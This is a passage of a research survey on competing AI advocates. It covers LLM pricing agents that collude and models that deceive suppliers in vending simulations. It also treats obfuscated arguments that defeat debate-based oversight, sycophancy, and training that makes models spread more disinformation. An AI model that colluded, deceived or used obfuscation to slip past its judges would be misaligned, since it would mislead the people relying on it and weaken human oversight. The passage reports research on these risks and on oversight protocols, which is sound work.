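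| Two patient agents, one with less data on its rival's prices | 7% |

These results mostly fit the theory, apart from the rise with three sellers. A short-sighted seller has little to lose from a price war, and a seller with poor data can't reliably detect a rival's price cut. Pairing a large model with a smaller version did not help buyers, though. Prices stayed 21 percent above the competitive level because the small model followed the large one's lead.

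The number of sellers needed to restore competition varies between models. In *Strategic AI in Cournot Markets* (2026), five firms run by GPT-4 chose how much to produce, and average prices were still 12 to 32 percent above the competitive level. In *Who Leads and Who Collects*, Lee (2026) used markets with four sellers, all run by copies of the same model. Each model was its provider's cheapest, with reasoning kept to a minimum. The Claude Haiku 4.5 sellers captured 79 percent of the extra profit a monopoly would bring, compared with 72 percent for a small Gemini model and 24 percent for a DeepSeek model. The GPT-5 nano sellers captured none of it, because they charged more than a monopolist would and lost customers. A high price alone is therefore weak evidence of cooperation, since it can also come from bad pricing.

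Lee also tested markets in which sellers used different companies' models. On average, these mixed markets were about as collusive as uniform ones, where every seller used the same model. Adding Gemini, which opened with the highest prices, made markets more collusive, and adding Claude made them less so. Only the market with one of each model was significantly less collusive than the average uniform market.

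A small experiment supports the idea that entry is effective against collusion. In *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents*, Garra (2026) added a third seller to a market of two DeepSeek-V3.1 agents. The newcomer set random prices around the old competitive level and did not try to undercut anyone, yet the two agents' prices fell below the new competitive level in all 14 runs. Warning the agents that someone was monitoring the market reduced the overpricing but did not eliminate it. The newcomer also took customers, so some of its effect was ordinary competition.

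Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports four simulated contests in which these three newer models ran vending machines at the same location. They did not collude, although all three deceived their suppliers. Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) describes an earlier contest in which competing models could email one another and tried to coordinate prices. GPT-5.6 Sol proposed a minimum price and soon sold below it.

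### How far prices resemble arguments

The pricing experiments show that language models can recognize when a rival might retaliate, and can hold back because of it. Advocates keeping a shared secret would need the same ability. But the agents in most of these experiments saw every rival's price after each round, while an AI advocate may never see what a rival tells its users. The experiment with unequal data suggests that this difference matters a lot.

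Disclosure is also harder to undo than a price cut, which a seller can reverse after a price war. Once newspapers have reported the fading batteries, the scooter firms can't return to silence, and a firm that expects this has more to lose by speaking first. But a single defector is enough to inform the public for good, whereas a seller who cuts prices for a month helps buyers only for that month. Pricing results are therefore a better guide to advocacy when new listeners keep arriving who haven't heard what earlier ones were told.

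The person who decides what to disclose may not be the one who sets the price. If a company instructs its chatbot never to discuss batteries, it makes no difference whether the chatbot would cooperate with rivals.

### Silence because nobody noticed

Two AI advocates may both fail to mention a fact because neither has the information. To the listener this looks the same as collusion, but it calls for a different remedy. If two chatbots were deliberately hiding a problem with the scooters' batteries, a large enough reward for revealing it would lead one of them to do so. The reward would do nothing if both had learned from the same reviews, all written when the scooters were new. Adding another chatbot that had learned from those reviews would not help either.

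Language models share many mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of over 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time, compared with 33 percent if they had chosen wrong answers at random. On another set, the figures were 42 and 13 percent. Models from the same company agreed somewhat more often than others. More accurate models also made more similar mistakes, even when they came from different companies and had different designs. One Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same answer to over 99 percent of the questions both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public connection between them.

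Forecasts show a similar pattern. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compares GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions about events whose outcomes are now known. The errors of each pair of models had a correlation between 0.74 and 0.82, where 1 is a perfect correlation. Similar training data and fine-tuning are possible causes. Part of the correlation is unavoidable, however, because an unlikely event makes every sensible forecaster wrong in the same direction. Some models may also have seen some outcomes in training.

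The multiple-choice figures have a similar weakness. If a question has one very tempting wrong answer, even unrelated models will often agree on it. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (Jo, 2026) shows that estimates of excess agreement can change drastically depending on how independent models are assumed to behave and which models and questions are chosen. The raw agreement still matters to listeners, whatever causes it, because they need to know how often a second model will catch what the first one missed.

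Suppose two chatbots each miss a given flaw 20 percent of the time. If their failures are independent, both miss it 4 percent of the time. If the failures have a correlation of 0.6, both miss it almost 14 percent of the time. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) warns that counting companies or model families can therefore overstate how diverse a group of models is, and recommends comparing the models' behavior directly.

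## Can an advocate win by making the truth too hard to check?

A listener can miss a flaw because neither chatbot noticed it, or because the message pointing it out is buried under too much other material. Most of the theorems so far rule out the second case by assumption. Gentzkow and Kamenica acknowledge that their model implicitly assumes no advocate can drown out another with useless messages.

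Suppose instead that a voter has time to read ten documents about the data center. One candidate's bot links to ten, including the utility's own forecast that bills will rise, so the voter can read them all. Then the other candidate's bot adds 990 accurate but useless documents. If the voter can't tell which ones matter and picks ten at random, the chance of reading the forecast falls from 100 percent to 1 percent. The voter could ignore everything the second bot sends, but would need to know already which bot to trust.

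In the courtroom model, full revelation was an equilibrium because neither side could undo what the other had revealed. That argument no longer works if an advocate can nearly undo it by flooding the listener with material. Flooding can also do more harm than staying silent.

### The arithmetic of checking

An advocate can hide a false step inside a long argument. If exactly one of N steps is false and the listener checks m of them at random, the chance of finding the false step is m/N. With two checks, that chance is 10 percent for a 20-step argument and 1 percent for a 200-step argument.

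Passing the checks is therefore weak evidence that a long argument is sound. If the listener thought the 200-step argument was 50 percent likely to be sound, finding two correct steps should raise that only to about 50.3 percent. A rational listener isn't fooled, but learns almost nothing. An advocate can still win this way if the listener only has to stay undecided, as when a defense lawyer argues before a judge who acquits when in doubt.

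If a rival knows which step is false and points to it, the listener needs only one check, however long the argument is. A rival who can narrow the error down to 50 of the 200 steps raises the listener's chance of finding it from 1 to 4 percent. If the rival knows only that an error exists, the chance stays at 1 percent. The rival can tell the listener that the argument contains an error, but a dishonest rival could say the same about a sound argument.

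Checking every step can also lead a checker who makes mistakes to reject a true claim. Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026), in *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, model a person who questions an AI system and rejects its claim as soon as one check fails. Each extra check makes the person more likely to reject a false claim, but also more likely to reject a true one. If the person wrongly faults one sound step in a hundred, a sound argument of 200 steps passes a complete check only 13 percent of the time.

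Splitting a review into small checks can help if each check becomes easy enough. Zhang and colleagues cite a 2020 experiment by Saunders and others in which each judge saw only one step of an argument. The judges could flag some invalid arguments, but their verdicts on individual steps varied too much for the combined verdict to be reliable.

### Sellers who gain from confusion

Competition can give sellers a reason to make checking harder. In *Search, Obfuscation, and Price Elasticities on the Internet* (2009), Glenn Ellison and Sara Fisher Ellison studied online shops that sold computer memory through a price-comparison site. Shoppers were extremely sensitive to price where comparison was easy, so the shops adopted practices that made comparison harder or less damaging to them. For instance, they advertised a basic product at a very low price, then steered visitors toward better, more profitable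 versions whose prices were harder to compare.

Adding sellers to a market can leave buyers more confused. In Bruce Carlin's *Strategic Price Complexity in Retail Financial Markets* (2009), firms sell identical products and choose how complicated to make their prices. Shoppers who understand the prices buy from the cheapest firm, and the rest choose at random. As more firms compete, they tend to make their prices more complicated.

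To see why in a simplified case, suppose each of n firms draws its price independently from the same range. A confused shopper buys from a given firm with probability 1/n, while an informed one buys from it only if it is the cheapest. Confusion therefore benefits any firm whose chance of being cheapest is below 1/n. Because a middling price has a fair chance of beating one rival but almost no chance of beating nine, the probability that a firm is in this position rises from 50 percent with two firms to 67 percent with five and 77 percent with ten.

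In Au and Kawai's model, by contrast, each seller disclosed more when there were more sellers. The buyer understood everything the sellers disclosed, so a seller could win only by looking better. When sellers can also affect how much buyers understand, adding competitors does not reliably help.

Limited attention creates a problem even when nobody intends to confuse listeners. Timothy Van Zandt's *Information Overload in a Network of Targeted Communication* (2004) treats a listener's attention as a resource that senders share. Each extra message uses up attention that other senders need, but its sender doesn't bear that loss. Raising the cost of sending can therefore benefit listeners and many senders, because senders drop their least useful messages. AI systems do the opposite by making one more message cost very little to write.

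### Arguments with a flaw that nobody can find

A rival can correct a misleading argument only by finding the false step, and may be unable to. In *Debate update*, Barnes and Christiano (2020) tested debate as a way to supervise AI by having people argue for opposite answers to physics questions before human judges. A dishonest debater could often build a long argument that both debaters knew was wrong, although neither could say where the error was. Barnes and Christiano call this an *obfuscated argument*.

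The strategy starts with an answer the debater must defend, true or not. The debater picks a related sub-claim that is probably true if the answer is right and about 50 percent likely if the answer is wrong. The sub-claim must sound like something an honest person would say and, if granted, must support the answer. The debater then defends the sub-claim in the same way and repeats the process for many rounds. By the end, the debater is either defending something true or has collected enough false assumptions to make the wrong answer easy to defend. Because the debater doesn't know which assumptions are false, even questioning a copy of the debater won't reveal them.

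A simple example is RSA-2048, a 617-digit number that is the product of two secret primes. An honest debater can show that it has prime factors by running a test that detects them without finding them, and proving that the test works. A dishonest debater picks a number X and claims that RSA-2048 has no prime factor below X and none above it. At least one of these claims is false, but if the honest debater could always tell which, they could factor the number. The honest debater can only say that there must be an error somewhere, and the dishonest debater can say the same about the honest debater's proof.

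Barnes and Christiano don't think this example would defeat a real debate, because the two arguments look so different. But they found no such difference in the physics debates, where honest arguments were also long and depended on many steps. One honest argument had about 30 steps, and less than half of it was written out. Judges often had to be at least 99 percent sure of a single step to side with the honest debater. If 30 steps must all hold and each is independently 99 percent certain, the conclusion is only 74 percent certain.

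Experts are often rightly confident because they have seen many similar problems, but they may have no short justification that a layperson could check. The difficulty therefore probably extends beyond physics, though the experiments don't show how common it is. Barnes and Christiano concluded that judges could trust a large argument only if random checks would find a flaw if the argument were wrong, either because it is not too large or because only many errors together could overturn it.

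### Writing out the whole argument

When Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed AI debate in 2018, they analyzed debaters with unlimited computing power, who can always find an opponent's error. In *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2023), Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras drop that assumption for the honest side. In their protocol, one debater must write out the entire argument in steps that a person could judge. The other points to one step, and the judge decides the debate by checking only that step.

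An honest debater can then win without doing much more computation than solving the problem requires, even if the opponent has unlimited computing power. The number of human judgments doesn't grow with the length of the argument. The RSA trick fails because the dishonest debater would have to write out a check of every possible factor, which is far more than any computer could write.

If human judgments are always definite, one judgment is enough. A second version allows for disagreement by having the first debater predict how people would judge each step. In the paper's example, an AI system reviewing studies of caffeine and learning leaves one out because it predicts that three quarters of people would see a clear flaw in the study's method. If the other debater objects, human raters look at the study, and the first debater wins if about three quarters of them see a flaw.

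The second version works well only if small changes in human judgment can't add up to a different conclusion. Brown-Cohen and colleagues require that if no judgment's probability changes by more than one percentage point, the probability of the final answer changes by less than K points. The number of human judgments needed then grows with K². If K stays the same as the argument gets longer, so does the number of judgments, but under the protocol as written that number is about 20 million even when K is 1. Far fewer might be enough in practice, since the proof only has to show that the number stops growing.

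The bigger limitation is that debaters must write out the whole argument. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* explains that an AI system can reach an answer in a few steps even when the version a human could judge is too long to produce. Debaters would then have to break the problem into parts and explore only some of them, which makes obfuscated arguments possible again.

When a debater can find the error and point it out, the judge has far less to check. *Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) measures the judge's work by *debate query complexity*, the smallest number of bits (0s and 1s) a judge must read to decide correctly. Suppose a calculation consists of a million simple logical operations with two inputs each. One debater writes down the result of every operation, and the other names one that is wrong. The judge reads the 20 bits that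 name it, then its result and its two inputs, which makes 23 bits. Doubling the number of operations adds one bit, so a trillion operations need 43.

The judge can't do much better than this, because if the answer depends on every bit of a million-bit input, the judge must read about 20 bits in any debate. But these results assume debaters with unlimited computing power, who can always find the faulty operation. Brown-Cohen and colleagues leave open whether the judge can still read so little when debaters have realistic limits. Reading a bit also takes much less work than judging, say, whether a study's method is sound.

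### Asking for probabilities instead of the flaw

Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, change what the second debater has to do. The first debater, the *prover*, argues for an answer. The second, the *estimator*, never has to find an error and only says how likely each claim is to be true. The debate proceeds as follows:

1. The prover gives an answer, and the estimator gives a probability that the claim in question is true.
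2. The prover breaks the claim into sub-claims and says whether the estimator's probability was too high, too low or about right.
3. The estimator gives probabilities for the sub-claims, including how they depend on each other. If these imply a different probability for the original claim, the prover gains from the gap if it called the direction correctly and loses if it called it wrongly.
4. The prover chooses one sub-claim, and the process repeats with that sub-claim.
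5. At the end, human judgment replaces the estimator's probabilities, and the prover gains or loses in the same way.

Suppose the prover offers ten sub-claims, of which one is false, and neither side knows which. The estimator can say that exactly one is false, so the argument fails, and that each has a 10 percent chance of being the false one. Not knowing where the flaw is now hurts the prover. To gain anything, it must find a probability that is badly wrong, but whichever sub-claim it picks is probably true, and the estimator already gave that sub-claim a 90 percent chance of being true. If the prover hides the flaw again in the next round, the estimator's error shrinks to about one percentage point.

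A dishonest estimator could give the same answer when all ten sub-claims are true. It would be completely wrong about the conclusion but only ten points off on each sub-claim, so an honest prover would have little error to expose. The protocol therefore needs a *stability* condition. An argument is ρ-stable if, whenever each sub-claim's answer has at most a probability ε of being wrong, the conclusion has at most a probability ρε of being wrong. An argument that needs all ten of its sub-claims to hold has a ρ of 10.

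Arguments from many pieces of evidence can be much more stable. Suppose two thirds of studies find that a drug works, and the conclusion is that most do. That conclusion fails only if at least a quarter of the favorable studies are wrong. A dishonest estimator must be off by an average of 25 percentage points on those studies, so ρ is 4 however many studies there are. The stakes also grow by a factor of ρ each round, so the penalty when the estimator is caught outweighs its earlier gains.

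An honest prover can win if the argument is stable and the prover can answer all the sub-claims. If the argument is unstable, an honest estimator can still stop a dishonest prover from benefiting. Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore say the protocol needs stability to be useful but not to be safe. The drawback is that the protocol rejects some true answers when the only argument for them is unstable.

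The guarantee holds on average over many questions, so the judge can still be wrong about a particular one. The estimator also has to be trained against a particular prover, and its computation may grow up to about eightfold for each additional sub-claim per round. The proof shows that a good estimator exists by describing a procedure for constructing one, but nobody can run that procedure because it needs the correct answers. Training would have to find a good estimator some other way. A corrected version in July 2026 also fixed an error in the original main theorem's definition of stability.

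### Conclusions that survive a few errors

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) achieves a stronger guarantee under the same stability condition, with simpler rules. Suppose a conclusion counts as true if a majority of 99 published papers support it, and a debater claims that 66 do. If the conclusion is false, at least 17 of those 66 claims must be false, so a random pick finds a false one at least a quarter of the time. If the debater claims only 50 supporting papers, a single false claim could change the result, and a random pick might find it just 2 percent of the time. The second debater may then object that the argument is too sensitive, and the first debater loses.

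If each paper's claim rests on a similar argument, and so on for five levels, one run of the debate has at least a 1 in 1,024 chance of catching a false conclusion. About 3,000 runs give a 95 percent chance of catching it, while checking everything would take about 9.5 billion judgments. The guarantee holds for each question, and both debaters do best by being honest whatever the other does. Li and colleagues also prove that no protocol can need fundamentally fewer human judgments if it can only ask people for their verdicts and can't use how they reach them. For a chain of steps that must all hold, the calculation is then the same as for checking steps at random.

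The second debater in this protocol doesn't need to know anything about papers. It calculates how sensitive the argument is and picks a claim at random, and a judge with a computer could do both without a second debater. In *How to Avoid Debate*, Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026) develop methods for checking a single AI system in this way, provided that its conclusion would survive a small share of wrong answers. They argue that debate relies on two doubtful assumptions, that the systems are equally able and that one of them is truthful. But if the conclusion depends on every answer being right, their verifier would have to check them all, unless the answers have a special mathematical structure.

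A rival is most valuable when any error in an argument would change its conclusion and the rival can find the error. A voter who hears that bills rose in 66 of 99 towns with new data centers can look up a few of those towns without help from the other candidate's bot. But if a forecast comes from a 200-step engineering model in which any error would change the result, the voter depends on the other side to find the mistake. For mathematical claims, Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest requiring proofs that a program such as Lean can check step by step, and keeping debate for claims that rest on less exact evidence.

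## What happens when advocates compete for listeners with biases?

Rival advocates say whatever wins the listener over, so they tell the truth only if the listener rewards it. A voter who can't check an engineering model may still want the right answer. Other listeners enjoy hearing that they were right all along, overlook certain costs, or judge evidence in ways an advocate can exploit, as when a debate judge falls for rhetorical tricks.

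### Readers who like to be agreed with

Mullainathan and Shleifer (2005), in *The Market for News*, model newspapers whose readers enjoy news that fits their beliefs. The papers never invent facts, but they can slant a story by leaving some out. A reader values a paper at

ū − χs² − φ(n − b)² − P

where ū is the basic value of news, s is the slant, n is the figure the paper reports, b is what the reader already believes and P is the price. The weights χ and φ measure how much the reader dislikes slant and how much the reader dislikes being contradicted. If d is what the full facts imply, the report that pleases this reader most is (φb + χd)/(φ + χ), a weighted average of the belief and the facts.

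Suppose the facts imply that a data center will add $24 a month to electricity bills, every reader expects it to add $10, and the two weights are equal. A newspaper with no competitors reports $17. If a second newspaper enters the market, it also reports $17, and competition lowers the price of both papers without changing what they report. If one of them reported $24 at the same price as the other, it would lose all its readers.

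Competition makes the slant worse when readers disagree. Suppose readers' expectations are spread evenly from $10 to $30, and their average, $20, is correct for data centers in general. A lone newspaper slants toward that average and reports $22. Two competing newspapers slant toward $5 and $35, beyond what the most extreme readers expect, and report $14.50 and $29.50. They move this far apart because papers with similar slants would have to cut prices to keep the readers between them. A publisher that owned both papers would slant them toward figures within the readers' range.

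Someone who reads both papers is better informed than the reader of a lone paper. One paper leaves out facts that point to high bills and the other leaves out facts that point to low ones, so together they include all the facts, which imply $24. Reading both helps less if the papers slant the same way. If the facts implied $40, the papers would report $22.50 and $37.50, and someone who read both would get only to $37.50.

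In this model, readers who care only about accuracy get unslanted news, even from a monopoly. Competing outlets move to the extremes to keep their prices up, so the model implies that two free chatbots competing only for users would move toward the middle instead. They would still slant toward any belief that all their users shared.

Chatbots tend to confirm what users already think. In *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026), people tried to discover the rule behind number sequences with a chatbot's help. The default chatbot behaved just like one told to supply confirming examples, and users became strongly committed to beliefs they had little evidence for.

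This can happen even if users don't enjoy agreement. *AI Sycophancy from Surprise-Based Verification* (2026) shows in theory that if users check surprising answers more often than expected ones, a model that aims to look reliable will shift its answers toward what users expect. If users checked both equally often, an unreliable model would instead exaggerate, moving its answers away from what users expect.

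However, confirming people's views doesn't always drive them apart. In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026), talking to a sycophantic chatbot brought participants' choices closer together on average. Sycophancy also puts some users off. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026) describes people who noticed it, stopped conversing with ChatGPT and used it only for practical tasks.

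### Fees that no hotel mentions

Competing firms can also fail to reveal a cost that customers overlook. Gabaix and Laibson (2006), in *Shrouded Attributes, Consumer Myopia, and Information Suppression in Competitive Markets*, give the example of a hotel room that costs $100 to supply. Guests who don't think ahead spend another $20 on extras such as parking and phone calls, which cost the hotel nothing to provide. Guests who think ahead avoid the extras, an inconvenience equivalent to losing $10.

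Strong competition forces hotels to use what they earn from extras to lower room prices. Suppose one hotel considers charging $100 for a room with free extras and advertising the charges its rivals hide. The table applies Gabaix and Laibson's formula to two mixes of guests.

| | 80% of guests unaware | 40% of guests unaware |
|---|---|---|
| Room price at a hotel that hides the extras | $84 | $92 |
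| Full cost there to an unaware guest | $104 | $112 |
| Full cost there to an informed guest, including inconvenience | $94 | $102 |
| Full cost at the honest hotel | $100 | $100 |

When 80 percent of guests are unaware, those who notice the advertisement save money by staying at their current hotel, avoiding the extras and paying $94. The honest hotel has taught its rivals' customers to save money but gained no business, which Gabaix and Laibson call the "curse of debiasing". When only 40 percent are unaware, the extras pay for a smaller discount, so informed guests prefer the honest hotel and hiding the price of extras no longer works.

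In general, firms keep hiding the extras if the share of unaware customers is greater than the cost of avoiding the extras divided by their price, which is 10/20 in this example. Neither more competitors nor free advertising changes that threshold. Customers may learn from experience or from consumer magazines, but firms can respond by inventing new fees.

A company that sells an AI assistant by subscription could face the same problem if it warned people that a free rival slips sponsored recommendations into its answers. Users who learned to ignore those recommendations would get the rival's help for free and have little reason to subscribe.

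### Stories that fit the past too well

Advocates often agree on the facts and compete over what they mean. Schwartzstein and Sunderam (2021), in *Using Models to Persuade*, assume that a listener adopts whichever explanation makes the known facts most probable. In their example, an entrepreneur's first two startups failed and the next three succeeded. The entrepreneur's true success rate never changed, and an investor starts out thinking every success rate is equally likely. If the investor believes the rate was constant, he gives the next startup a 57 percent chance of success. Under that explanation, the exact sequence of results had a 1.7 percent chance of occurring.

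A persuader who wants the investor to put in money can say that the entrepreneur changed after the second failure, so only the last three startups count. This raises the forecast to 80 percent. The run of results also has an 8.3 percent chance under this false story, which is higher than under the true one, so the investor finds the false story more convincing. The persuader could choose when the change happened after seeing the results, so the story is overfitted, meaning that it is based on a pattern that arose by chance.

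Adding a second persuader who argues against investing leads persuaders to tell stories that fit the facts even better, but listeners then learn less from those facts. If a story makes the facts likely no matter what is true, listeners who believe it can't use the facts to work out what is true.

Suppose two bots argue over whether a data center will raise bills, and the voter starts out thinking there is a 50 percent chance that it will. To move the voter to 80 percent, the first bot needs a story that makes the known facts four times as likely if bills will rise as if they won't. At best, that story makes the facts certain if bills will rise and 25 percent likely if they won't, an average of 62.5 percent. The second bot can beat it with a story that moves the voter to 30 percent and makes the facts 71 percent likely on average. The first can reply with a story that moves the voter to 65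 percent and makes the facts 77 percent likely on average. The replies end only when the winning story makes the facts certain whether or not bills will rise, which puts the voter back at 50 percent.

Schwartzstein and Sunderam prove that this is the only equilibrium when the advocates want to move the listener in opposite directions and the listener will consider any explanation. In the startup example, competition protects the investor from a misleading story by keeping the investor from learning anything from the evidence. The investor ends up at 50 percent, which is closer to the correct 57 than the lone persuader's 80. But after ten successes in a row, the correct forecast would be 92 percent, and opposed persuaders would still leave the investor at 50.

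Admitting that some results were luck puts an honest advocate at a disadvantage. The correct forecast is 57 percent, but a persuader who wants investment can push the investor's forecast to 99 percent against an opponent who tells the true story. An opponent who wants the investor to reach 57 percent, but will tell any well-fitting story that leads there, can hold the forecast to 76 percent.

The result weakens if some facts allow only one reading, since those facts still change what the listener believes. Persuaders get their advantage from fitting a story to known facts, so the result should also weaken if listeners make advocates say in advance how they will interpret each possible outcome, as scientists do when they register their hypotheses before an experiment.

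### One study quoted twice

Suppose a voter thinks there is a 50 percent chance that bills will rise, then reads a study predicting that they will. If the study was twice as likely to predict a rise if one is coming as if one isn't, the voter should move to 67 percent. If two bots quote the study and the voter treats them as independent sources, the voter doubles the odds twice, to four to one, and moves to 80 percent. With three bots, the voter would move to 89 percent.

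This *correlation neglect* gives competing advocates a reason to repeat their evidence. If the other side has one equally strong study that predicts no increase, the two studies cancel out, and the voter should put the chance of an increase at 50 percent. But if two bots quote the first study and one quotes the second, the voter ends up at 67 percent. The losing side's easiest reply is to have its own study repeated too.

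Repeating both studies equally doesn't fully solve the problem. If the first study gives three-to-one odds that bills will rise and the second gives two-to-one odds that they won't, the voter should be 60 percent sure that bills will rise. If three bots quote each study, the voter still leans the right way but is too confident, at 77 percent.

A single advocate can mislead a listener much more often by controlling many sources instead of one. Levy, Moreno de Barreda and Razin (2022), in *Persuasion with Correlation Neglect*, consider an advocate that wants the listener to be wrong about a yes-or-no question. The listener knows how accurate each source is but believes that the sources err independently. With one source, the advocate can make the listener at least two-to-one confident in the wrong answer a third of the time. With ten, it can do so two thirds of the time. Each of the ten is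 right 60 percent of the time, but the advocate coordinates their errors so that all ten are right in a third of cases, and six are wrong and four right in the rest. As the number of sources grows, the advocate can succeed almost every time.

Experiments confirm that people make this mistake, though not always. Enke and Zimmermann (2019), in *Correlation Neglect in Belief Formation*, found that many people double-count overlapping sources. On a scale from 0 (fully allowing for the overlap) to 1 (ignoring it), the median participant scored 0.68. The median was still 0.65 with higher stakes, but it was 0 in a simpler version of the task. Hossain and Okui (2019), in *Belief Formation Under Signal Correlation*, found that people give too much weight to sources that overlap moderately or strongly and too little to those that overlap slightly.

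Two chatbots may draw on the same report without citing it, so their agreement looks to users like independent confirmation.

### Language models trained to win an audience

These models describe what competing advocates would do once they learned what wins. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained two small open language models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, to win and measured how honest they remained. The language models had instructions to stay truthful as they wrote sales pitches from Amazon product descriptions, campaign statements from candidates' biographies, and social media posts from news articles.

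For each item, a model wrote two messages. Twenty simulated people, all played by GPT-4o mini but each with a different life story, each picked the message they preferred. El and Zou then trained the model on the majority's choices. In a second version, the model also learned to predict the reasons the simulated people gave. The trained models won between 50.1 and 57.5 percent of contests against their untrained versions.

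GPT-4o compared each message with its source and flagged problems. The table shows the percentage of messages it flagged.

| Problem | Model | Before training | Trained on choices | Trained on choices and reasons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misrepresented products | Qwen | 0.9 | 1.4 | 1.3 |
| | Llama | 2.3 | 2.4 | 2.6 |
| Election disinformation | Qwen | 5.7 | 7.0 | 7.2 |
| | Llama | 5.1 | 6.4 | 6.4 |
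| Social media disinformation | Qwen | 1.7 | 4.0 | 4.8 |
| | Llama | 7.8 | 6.6 | 5.5 |

Populist rhetoric in campaign statements also rose, from 27 to 30 percent for Qwen and from 23 to about 25 percent for Llama. In one sales pitch, a trained model described a watch case as silicone, which the product description never mentioned. In one post, it changed the reported death toll of a bombing from 78 to 80.

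El and Zou emphasize relative increases, which make these changes look larger. For example, they report 188.6 percent more disinformation on social media, which is Qwen's rise from 1.7 to 4.8 percent. Their abstract also pairs a 6.3 percent gain in sales with a 14 percent rise in deceptive marketing, but these come from different training methods. The method that raised sales by 6.3 percent raised misrepresentation by 5.7 percent. The 14 percent rise is also fragile, because El and Zou ran the GPT-4o check three times, and in two of the runs the trained and untrained Llama models had exactly the same rate of misrepresentation.

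The results also depend on the audience. When El and Zou gave the simulated people demographic profiles instead of life stories, the models' average success rose at least as much. Misrepresentation and populism still increased, by averages of 18 and 19 percent, but election disinformation didn't change on average and encouragement of unsafe behavior fell slightly.

El and Zou tested whether the gains carried over to people by showing participants pairs of sales pitches. Participants preferred the trained Llama model's pitch to the untrained one's in 520 of 925 cases, or 56 percent. The test doesn't show whether false claims caused this preference, or whether anyone believed them. El and Zou acknowledge that real users might know enough to penalize invented facts, which could reduce the problem.

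The experiment also provides little evidence about the effects of adding a competitor. Each advocate wrote its messages from the source text alone, so none ever answered another, and the simulated people could not look anything up. A monopolist could train its model in the same way by testing two drafts of an advertisement and keeping the more popular one, so the results are better evidence about the effects of optimizing for an audience's approval.

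Work using other setups also finds that incentives matter. *Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives* (2026) reports that one model's deception rate was 21 percent before further training, 23 to 25 percent after training toward business goals, and 17 to 18 percent after training toward honesty. The paper calls this directional evidence, not a confirmed replication of its results with another model. *Paying for Honesty Without Knowing the Truth* (2026) reviews earlier studies and repeatedly finds that AI agents in markets behave worse when honesty isn't rewarded.

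Lying more doesn't always help an advocate win, though. The competing bidders in *Evolving Deception* (2026) deceived by default. When explicitly allowed to deceive, GPT-5 lied more often but didn't win more contracts. In contests with several rounds, one group of models won 80 percent of the time when the instructions didn't mention deception, and 66 percent when they allowed it.

### When a rival gains by exposing a trick

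Rivals can also expose an advocate's deception. The economist Carl Shapiro made this argument about hidden costs in 1995, in a passage that Gabaix and Laibson quote. He wrote that a manufacturer could win customers by keeping the full cost of owning its product low and telling them what it was. In El and Zou's experiment, however, no seller could point out that the product description never mentioned silicone.

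An advocate gains from exposing a trick only if listeners who learn of it switch to that advocate. A shopper who wants silicone and can look up the product description has a good reason to leave a seller who lied about the material. A hotel guest who learns about hidden extras may have no reason to switch, as the example with 80 percent unaware guests shows. Readers who enjoy slanted news won't switch to a rival paper because it supplies the missing facts. An advocate who attacks an overfitted story must offer one that fits better, and the true story often doesn't fit better.

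Double-counting is probably the easiest of the four biases to correct. If two bots quote the same study, their opponent gains directly by pointing this out, because the voter in the example then drops from 67 percent to the correct 50. The voter can confirm the overlap by comparing two citations, and results from Enke and Zimmermann's simpler task suggest that people allow for an overlap when the problem is easy enough.

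Even a rival that would gain at first may never see what a chatbot said in private. Or, like the two scooter firms, it may fear retaliation because it uses the same trick.

Guarantees can make honesty profitable even when no rival exposes false claims, but competition can weaken this effect. *Strategic Exploitation in LLM Agent Markets* (2026) simulated online markets with AI sellers. Deception almost disappeared when sellers had both reputations and warrants backing their claims, even if they faced higher platform fees or heavy debts. In a price war, however, deception rose to about the level found in markets with reputations alone.

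Buyers who count on rivals to expose deception may also check less for themselves, like the less skeptical buyers in the experiment by Penczynski and colleagues.

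## Do AI persuaders on opposite sides cancel each other out?

The political scientist David Broockman has offered the hopeful conjecture that if both sides in politics use AI, their efforts will roughly cancel out and people will hear better arguments. The first prediction is about where opinion ends up and the second is about what people learn, so either could come true without the other.

### Balanced opinions and better-informed people

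Opposing AI persuaders can cancel each other out on a factual question without informing the listener. For example, two bots competed over whether a data center would raise electricity bills, telling stories that fit the evidence better and better. The voter ended up back where they started, thinking there was a 50 percent chance that bills would rise.

Vote switches can cancel out even when persuasion has helped the voters. If ten voters who care about jobs switch to one candidate and ten who care about household bills switch to the other, the totals stay the same, but all twenty may have made a better choice.

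When each person hears only one side, opposing persuaders can also make beliefs less accurate without changing the average belief. Suppose everyone gives a claim a 50 percent chance of being true. Half of them talk to a bot that moves them up 13 points, and the other half to a bot that moves them down 13 points. The average belief is still 50 percent, but the average squared error has risen from 0.25 to 0.267, whether the claim is true or false. If chance decides who hears which side, equal and opposite pushes always raise the average squared error by the square of the push.

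### How persuasive one AI system is

A push of 13 points is realistic. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 listeners and 18,978 conversations. In the first three, listeners rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100 before and after a text chat with a person or an AI system that argued for it. Ordinary people raised agreement by 4.7 points, professional canvassers by 6.9, and elite debaters, four of them world champions, by 8.3. The AI systems raised it by about 13.

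The AI systems won mainly by giving more information faster. They wrote 294 words per reply, almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 words and took about a minute and a half. When the researchers limited an AI system to the debaters' speed and reply length, its checkable claims fell from about 37 to 12 per conversation, and it did no better than debaters who had trained against it.

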